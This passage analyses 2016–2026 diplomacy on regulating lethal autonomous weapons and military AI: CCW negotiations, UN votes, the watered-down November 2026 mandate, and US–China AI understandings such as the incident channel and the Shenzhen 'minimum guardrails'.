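Members met informally until 2016, and in 2017 a group of governmental experts took over the work. The experts agreed on some general principles by 2019. Two of these are that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook).

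Governments disagreed on whether they needed new law. By the CCW's review conference in December 2021, 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument, according to Amnesty International. Russia, India and the United States doubted the need for one, and the conference agreed only to continue discussions, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

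In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots. The next month CCW members gave the experts until 2026 to formulate the elements of an instrument.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the yearly votes show where governments stand. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

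| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

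The figures for 2023 come from a United Nations press release, and those for 2024 from the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Bruun and colleagues list the states that voted against the 2025 resolution. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists those that voted against the 2026 resolution.

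Small changes in vote totals mean little because attendance varies. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and 164 in the full Assembly less than a month later.

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. Its policy changed less than these votes suggest, because it had opposed treaty negotiations all along. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the 2024 resolution arranged only informal consultations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed anything more. The 2025 resolution required even less of governments but mentioned future negotiations as the aim. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration, greater international tension and the wording all probably contributed to the switch.

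Support for a treaty is also weaker than the votes suggest. In the 2026 resolution, states called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which need not be binding. Britain, South Korea and Japan neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained on it. Yet all three resisted binding rules in Geneva in November 2026, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

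### The text of September 2026

From 2024 the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a draft as the talks went on. Many governments favoured a two-tier design. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and would place limits and requirements on the rest. Using weapons of the first kind is already illegal, so most of the new obligations would be in the second tier. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that governments disagreed about where to draw the lines, and that a small group preferred to have none.

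Delegates argued at length over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the description of the weapons to include "lethal". Most others wanted to delete the word, partly because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify targets as well as select and engage them, and warned that a broader description could include ordinary guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues think these arguments reflected a deeper disagreement about which weapons governments wanted to keep out of any agreement.

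Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states that were ready at the end of 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Another 26 joined in March 2026 and four more by early September, bringing the total to 76. That total included 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority.

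Those 76 states had endorsed versions of the draft that were stronger than the one the group adopted. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, after officials had switched off the UN's cameras and asked outside observers to leave. According to a summary of that report in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two delegations removed:

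- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations in their use
- a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack

The Post relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. Human Rights Watch (2026) gives a similar account of the changes and lists others. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether people can explain and trace what a system did. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, while the draft referred to international law in general. This leaves out human rights law, which matters most when police use such weapons outside a war.

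Early on 5 September, all 128 members accepted what remained of the text. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. The last point was a concession by the United States, which had argued in 2025 that control and judgement were useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. The text isn't binding, but two governments spent 15 hours editing it, which suggests they expected it to influence later rules.

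### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

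Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Jurist reported that by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

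Supporters of a treaty then gave up most of their proposal in about a day and a half. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for the changes below. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's newsletter, supports a treaty, but the wording he records is more useful here than his verdict on it.

| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
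| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
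| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Russia reportedly would not accept the terms "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

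The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

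Nakamitsu's description is fair if the comparison is with 2023. Under the earlier mandate, the experts were to produce only elements of an instrument, whereas under the new one they are to produce the instrument itself. But governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty, and such an agreement is the lowest level of success on the scale used here. The campaigners are also right that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over the text and over whether it becomes law.

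### The objectors' reasons

The main argument against a treaty is that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions in attack, whatever weapon they use. The United States therefore prefers guidelines on applying the existing rules. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey support that position. Most governments at the conference replied that states wrote those rules for human decisions, not automated targeting.

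The argument does not fully explain the September deletions. Guidelines on obeying existing law could easily require weapons to behave predictably, since a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful. A defender of the American position could answer that the law contains no separate test of predictability, so adding one to guidelines meant to describe existing law would create new law.

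Objectors also say that nobody has settled what a treaty would cover. India and Israel, for example, questioned whether human control would have to apply during design and deployment as well as use. This objection weakened in September, when all the members accepted a description of the weapons. But a description that is good enough for talks may still be too vague for a prohibition, because an army needs to know which of its existing systems it would have to give up.

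Some fear that rivals would not comply. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to break their commitments and saw no reliable way to verify compliance. Russia has been more direct about its military interests, arguing in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It cited the paper again at the conference.

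### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), shows how governments behave when none of them has a veto. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, and each has ended with a non-binding text that governments can endorse or ignore.

About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the text of the first summit, in The Hague. A similar number endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

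The United States' refusal to endorse the Spanish declaration makes its stated preference for voluntary rules in the CCW harder to take at face value. It may have disliked particular passages in the declaration, or it may accept voluntary rules only if it has a large part in writing them. In 2023 it launched its own political declaration on military AI, which many allies joined.

In November 2025 the United States also opposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI, after voting for a similar one in 2024. The new resolution's main practical step was a three-day exchange of views. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is to international control of AI in general, so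 it would apply at least as strongly to a treaty on frontier AI as to one on weapons.

### Why the November conference failed

Four causes could explain the result: governments may have had no overlapping interests, they may have doubted that anyone could verify an agreement, disputes outside the talks may have interfered, or the consensus rule may have let a few states block the rest.

The evidence for conflicting interests is the most extensive. Washington and Moscow objected to the substance of the rules in September and to the mandate in November. American diplomats formally approached at least six governments to win support for their position on the September text, Le Poidevin reports. Both countries also have a growing military stake in the technology. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* describes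 Russian drones that can detect and engage targets on their own. The American military reportedly used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Requiring people to review every target that AI identifies could slow operations on that scale.

Public opinion did little to change these interests. In a poll published in October by Aguirre's Future of Life Institute and the survey company Dynata, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. That is overwhelming support, even in a poll commissioned by a campaigning organisation. The British government still resisted binding rules a month later.

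The members' interests did overlap a little. They all accepted the September text and preferred two more years of work to ending the talks. In Sebenius's terms, the zone of possible agreement included a vague mandate and probably voluntary guidelines, but not a binding protocol.

The evidence that verification mattered is weaker. Outsiders struggle to observe these weapons. Burkhalter writes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon, although campaigners and journalists had reported their use in Ukraine. But none of the published accounts of the conference describes a dispute over inspections, and the delegates did not get far enough to discuss them. CCW members also banned blinding lasers without any inspectors. Doubts about verification may have made the military powers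 less interested in a treaty, but delegates did not argue over them in November.

An outside dispute over the EU's role as an observer did disrupt the conference. The EU has often used its speaking time at CCW meetings to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and to be cut off if any member complained that they were being political. In the week before the conference, Russia held up two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war over the same demand, and both ended without an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Neither meeting was about autonomous weapons, so the dispute was probably more than a pretext for obstructing a treaty on them.

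The quarrel delayed the talks but probably did not decide their result. Delegates found a way to continue, and Russia's last objections were to the wording of the mandate. Russia had also opposed a treaty in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to Russia's conditions for observers but also opposed a treaty.

The consensus rule is the clearest reason why the conference produced no negotiating mandate. A two-thirds vote would have required 86 of the CCW's 128 members. If the 98 states counted in mid-conference included about the same proportion of non-members as the 76 counted in September, about 90 of them could have voted. Some were only open to negotiating, so the margin would have been thin, but the vote might well have succeeded. A simple majority would have been much easier to reach.

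But a vote would not have brought in the objectors. The United States could not have blocked the declaration in Spain or the resolutions in New York, and it still refused to support them. Without the consensus rule, the conference might have started negotiations and eventually produced a protocol that the main military powers ignored, much like the coalition treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The rule therefore explains why most governments did not get their negotiations, but even without it, conflicting interests would probably have kept the United States and Russia from being bound.

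The causes have different implications for other agreements:

| If this was the main cause | Other agreements on military AI | A US–China limit on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting interests | Poor prospects wherever armies already rely on the technology | Poor prospects if Washington rejects international control of AI in general |
| Difficulty of verification | Poor prospects for limits on software, better for visible conduct | Little bearing on large training runs, which are easier to detect |
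| The dispute over Ukraine | Poor prospects while the war lasts, if Russia must take part | Little bearing |
| The consensus rule | Better prospects in forums that vote | Little bearing, because both countries must agree under any rule |

The November result is therefore moderate evidence against American willingness to accept binding limits on AI. The evidence is not stronger because a government can reject a global weapons treaty and still make a bargain with its main rival, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on AI in the same week. A later administration might also return to the 2024 policy, although that policy did not include a treaty either.

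The result reveals much less about China, which abstained on the resolutions of 2023 and 2025 and was not among the governments that the EU diplomats named as resisting binding rules in November. China may be more willing than the United States to accept a limit, or it may have had no need to object while Russia and the United States were doing so.

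## Wider AI agreements made or missed in the same period

On Thursday 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the word "negotiate", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. By the American account, they agreed that AI needs "minimum guardrails". If failure on autonomous weapons is a sign that wider agreements will fail too, there should be little to show for the wider AI diplomacy of 2024 to 2026. Yet governments produced several texts and understandings:

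| Agreement or proposal | Parties | Subject | Legal force | Verification | Military uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Early signatories included the US, Britain and the EU | AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify | Parties report to each other | National defence excluded |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | Human control of nuclear weapons | Political statement | None | Covered |
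| UN resolution on military AI, November 2025 | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | All military AI | Not binding | None | Covered |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstaining | AI in nuclear command systems | Not binding | None | Covered |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Warnings about AI incidents | Announced by both, no treaty | None announced | Unclear |
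| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | AI safety and security | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No specific rules reported |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | US and China | "Minimum guardrails" and military decisions | Spoken | None announced | Covered in the American account |
| Guterres's proposal, 23 November 2026 | All countries, if they agree | Managing AI risks | None yet | Independent oversight proposed | Unspecified |

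### A binding treaty without defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Eleven countries from outside the Council, including the United States, Japan and Israel, helped to negotiate it. China took no part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

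Parties to the convention must make sure that the AI systems their public authorities use are consistent with human rights, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge harmful decisions. A government can apply the same obligations to private companies or choose other measures for them. The convention mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so it barely covers the training of frontier AI. It does not cover national defence.

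Aguirre had observed that civilian bodies agree more easily because they avoid military questions, as the convention does. It shows that a large group of mostly friendly governments could write binding law on AI in years when states in the CCW could not even agree to negotiate. But it is poor evidence of whether rivals can agree, because neither Russia nor China took part in the negotiations. The United States also committed itself to little by signing without ratifying.

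### The votes on military AI and nuclear command

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved two resolutions on AI. The one on military AI in general, which provides for a three-day exchange of views, passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

The other resolution dealt only with AI in the systems that nuclear-armed states use to command their weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and received 51 fewer votes in favor than the broader resolution, probably because it asked for more. According to Klare, it called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. Governments abstain for many reasons, including objections to a single phrase, but the two results are a reason not to assume that narrow subjects are easy to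 agree on.

The United States voted against the nuclear resolution as well, although an American president had affirmed the same principle with Xi a year before.

### From Lima to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi made that statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control in 2022, so China's agreement was what was new. Both governments included the point in their public summaries of the meeting, but neither offered a way to verify it.

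Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI entered the talks through the trade ministries. Shortly before the Washington summit, officials held their first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Expectations for the summit were low. Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In late September he also said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. By contrast, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced slowdowns that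 month, and OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments could share warnings about AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. On 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American one on the channel and the dialogue, so the two sides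 almost certainly agreed on both.

The channel limits nothing, so it is not arms control. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted it to let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning might stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack, a problem that The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed among the open questions before the summit. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

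Using the channel could still be harder than agreeing to it, because a government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its models admits a weakness to its main rival and may reveal what the model can do. We will therefore learn more about the two governments' willingness to cooperate from the first serious incident than we did from the announcement.

A small disagreement from September gives some reason for caution about American summaries of these meetings. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about this, a spokesperson replied only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (Zhao (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The White House seems to have presented China's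 polite failure to object as agreement.

Chinese summaries can also overstate the other side's willingness to cooperate. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official report of the September talks, reports that Trump said AI concerns the future of humanity and the two countries should cooperate more on it. That is hard to reconcile with his refusal to work with Xi on governing AI, unless he meant only that they should keep talking.

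### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence at the Shenzhen meeting and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". He said the same day that he opposed strong regulations meant to control the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

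The military part comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC a day later. He listed it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving the agreement in two forms:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

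A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision made by AI would prohibit a drone from choosing and attacking a target by itself. A rule requiring human involvement only in launching a major operation would let an officer order an attack and leave every choice of target to the drones. Armies have little reason to want machines that start wars, so both governments would give up almost nothing by accepting the weaker rule.

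The weaker reading also fits what American diplomats had done in Geneva in September, when they removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI. A government can oppose that requirement and promise, without contradicting itself, that a human will launch each major operation. If the weaker reading is right, the Shenzhen understanding is not a sign that Washington was becoming more willing to accept limits on autonomous weapons.

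In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks, and should make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not claim that Trump agreed, and it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. The only joint result it reports is that the two sides plan to draft an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". A longer Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reports that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation.

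There was no agreed public text to settle the difference. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

China's silence is evidence against Bessent's claim but not proof, because official summaries leave things out. In 2024 the Chinese summary did include the statement on nuclear weapons, so Beijing has been willing to publish a commitment of this kind. A forecaster might start with a 70% chance that Xi had accepted a rule on military decisions. The Chinese account might have a 30% chance of omitting the rule if he had accepted it and a 95% chance if he had not. The omission would then lower the forecast to about 42%. These numbers are guesses, but the omission would still matter under other plausible ones.

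### The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal

Ten days before Shenzhen, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

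Like the coalition treaties on mines and cluster munitions, the Paris Call leaves out the main powers, but it lacks the treaties' strict rules. Unlike the treaties, it was signed by several leading producers. OpenAI and Anthropic can change how they test models without waiting for the US government. They can also stop whenever testing becomes inconvenient, and a company that already shares its models with outside testers may have promised nothing new.

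On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference ended, António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework would be the broadest agreement in the table, but so far Guterres has only requested it. He had also set 2026 as the date for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and governments ended that year without a mandate to negotiate one. His term as secretary-general ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet the new deadline.

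### Does narrow failure go with broad failure?

The next table sorts the agreements by how much they require and by who takes part. It includes the Geneva mandate and the Spanish summit's declaration on military AI for comparison. Subjects are in brackets.

| What it asks for | Some countries, without China | United States and China | Most of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rules | Council of Europe convention (AI outside defence) | None | None |
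| Principles for conduct | Spanish declaration (military AI) | Nuclear statement of 2024 (nuclear use); Shenzhen, by the American account (military decisions) | Resolution on nuclear command (nuclear use) |
| Testing or warnings | Paris Call (AI in general) | Incident channel (AI in general) | None |
| Further talks | None | AI dialogue (AI in general) | Resolution on military AI; Geneva mandate (autonomous weapons) |

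Governments kept producing wider AI texts throughout the period, so failure on autonomous weapons did not predict failure on broader agreements if any agreed text counts as success. It did if success means binding limits that both the United States and China accept, because there were none on autonomous weapons or on AI in general.

That second result adds little support to the dry-run argument. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave a binding US–China limit on AI a 4% chance by the end of 2026 if the weapons talks succeeded and a 2% chance if they failed. The chance of no limit would have been 96% or 98%, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the two outcomes are connected.

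The record of one government across several forums is more useful. Under Biden, the United States signed the Council of Europe convention, made the nuclear statement with Xi and voted for a resolution on military AI. Under Trump, it voted against both resolutions of 2025, declined to sign the Spanish declaration, resisted a mandate in Geneva and stayed out of the Paris Call. Each administration was consistent across subjects that ranged from nuclear command to the testing of commercial models. A common cause, American opposition to international control of AI, explains this pattern better than anything particular to autonomous weapons.

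The agreements with China are the exceptions. Trump's government was willing to deal directly with Beijing on AI in the same months that it was refusing multilateral texts. Its resistance in Geneva is therefore a fairly good guide to how it will vote at the UN, but a worse guide to what it might arrange with China alone. That resistance would also be a bad sign for Guterres's framework, which would need American consent to work.

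### Did the nuclear statement lead to more?

Some of what followed appears to build on the 2024 nuclear statement, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the same two countries extended the principle two years later to all kinds of major military operations.

But events in the year in between don't fit that account well. In November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution that contained the principle Biden had affirmed. It may have objected only to the forum or to other passages, but such a vote would have been more awkward if the statement had created real momentum.

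The people were different as well. The AI dialogue of 2026 grew out of trade talks, and the treasury secretary was the main official explaining it. Nothing in the public accounts connects it to the officials who handled nuclear risk under Biden. The phrase about human control did survive, but it is an obvious one that governments had been using in the CCW for years.

Other causes were stronger in 2026 than in 2024. The technology had advanced, executives were warning of catastrophe, and the two presidents had begun to meet every few months. These changes would probably have produced an incident channel even without the nuclear statement. The statement may have made the Shenzhen understanding slightly easier to reach by showing that Beijing could accept such language, though the Chinese account doesn't confirm that Beijing accepted any more of it.

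### Do shallow agreements come first?

The United States and China reached only shallow agreements on AI in this period. They affirmed a principle, opened a channel and promised more talks. Downs and colleagues would expect this of rivals with no means of enforcement. Analysts cited by ABC News likewise thought that modest steps were possible but that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, since both countries treat AI as a field of economic and military competition.

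The prediction that shallow agreements come first can be confirmed only if deeper ones follow, and none has so far. One may still come, since the next step after the partial test ban took 33 years. The order in the wider record contradicts the prediction, because the only binding treaty is also the oldest item in the table. Its members were mostly friendly governments, so depth seems to have depended more on who took part than on how long they had been making agreements.

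The two governments could go further by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in one agreed text, naming the officials who answer the incident channel, or defining which incidents oblige them to send a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text from that meeting would be modest evidence that these agreements build on one another, while a fourth round of general remarks would suggest that the agreements are substituting for commitments.

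### Geneva and Shenzhen compared

The Geneva and Shenzhen meetings ended two days apart, and both dealt with how far humans must control military AI. The same American administration resisted binding rules in Geneva and announced an agreement in Shenzhen. The meetings are the most closely matched pair of cases in this period, because the technology and the ongoing wars were also the same.

The most obvious explanation is the number of governments involved. Two leaders can agree on a sentence quickly, while any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision by objecting. Russia, which objected most persistently in Geneva, had no say in Shenzhen.

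But the two meetings also had different aims. In Geneva, diplomats were choosing words that might later become law, and each government had to consider which of its weapons those words would cover. In Shenzhen, the leaders left "minimum" undefined. Trump and Xi might also have failed if they had tried to settle in writing when a person must approve a target, and CCW members might have agreed quickly if they had voted only on whether a human should be involved in launching major military operations.

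The two results were also more alike than "success" and "failure" suggest, because both were vague. Governments left Geneva with a mandate to elaborate an instrument of unknown legal force, and the two presidents left Shenzhen with guardrails of unknown content. Campaigners were disappointed because they had hoped for a treaty negotiation in Geneva, but the Shenzhen result in November looked like progress because Trump had said in September that he would not move towards guardrails at all.

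Two cases can't show which difference mattered. They differed in the number of parties, the presence of Russia, the demands of the text and the legal setting, and any of these could explain the contrast. Chance could too, since two tosses of a fair coin come out differently half the time. The cases also aren't fully independent, because one government's policy shaped both.

A case that changed only one factor would provide better evidence. If the United States and China negotiated alone on autonomous weapons and produced detailed rules, that would suggest that the CCW's size and consensus rule were the main obstacles. If they failed, the subject would seem to be the problem. A UN vote on Bessent's wording would be an easier test, because it would keep the undemanding content of Shenzhen and change only the forum.

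### Chips on Monday, guardrails on Thursday

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi went ahead with the meeting and called for cooperation on AI safety. He also warned Trump about Taiwan. In July 2024, by comparison, China had put off arms-control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

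Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The events of that week partly support him, because a dispute over chips did not prevent a conversation about safety. Rivalry over the technology therefore does not rule out every agreement on it.

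Keeping the two apart was easy, however, because neither side gave up anything in Shenzhen that it could have traded for chips. China may also have cared less about the restrictions than Washington supposed. The best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence was the H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

A limit on training frontier AI would be much harder to separate from the dispute, because inspectors would have to count chips, which are what the United States restricts. China would have an obvious reason to ask for access to better chips in exchange for a cap. Xi had already complained in September, in general terms, about the two countries guarding against each other on AI. If China asked for better chips, Washington would have to choose between the cap and the restrictions that help preserve its lead. Negotiators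 could not separate chips from the deal in the way the Soviet Union separated intermediate-range missiles from the Reykjavik package.

The AI dialogue is already tied to trade in a simpler sense, because it began inside the trade consultations. This origin gave it regular meetings and senior officials, which may be an advantage over the CCW's expert talks. It also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes, and the two countries' tariff truce expires in January 2027.
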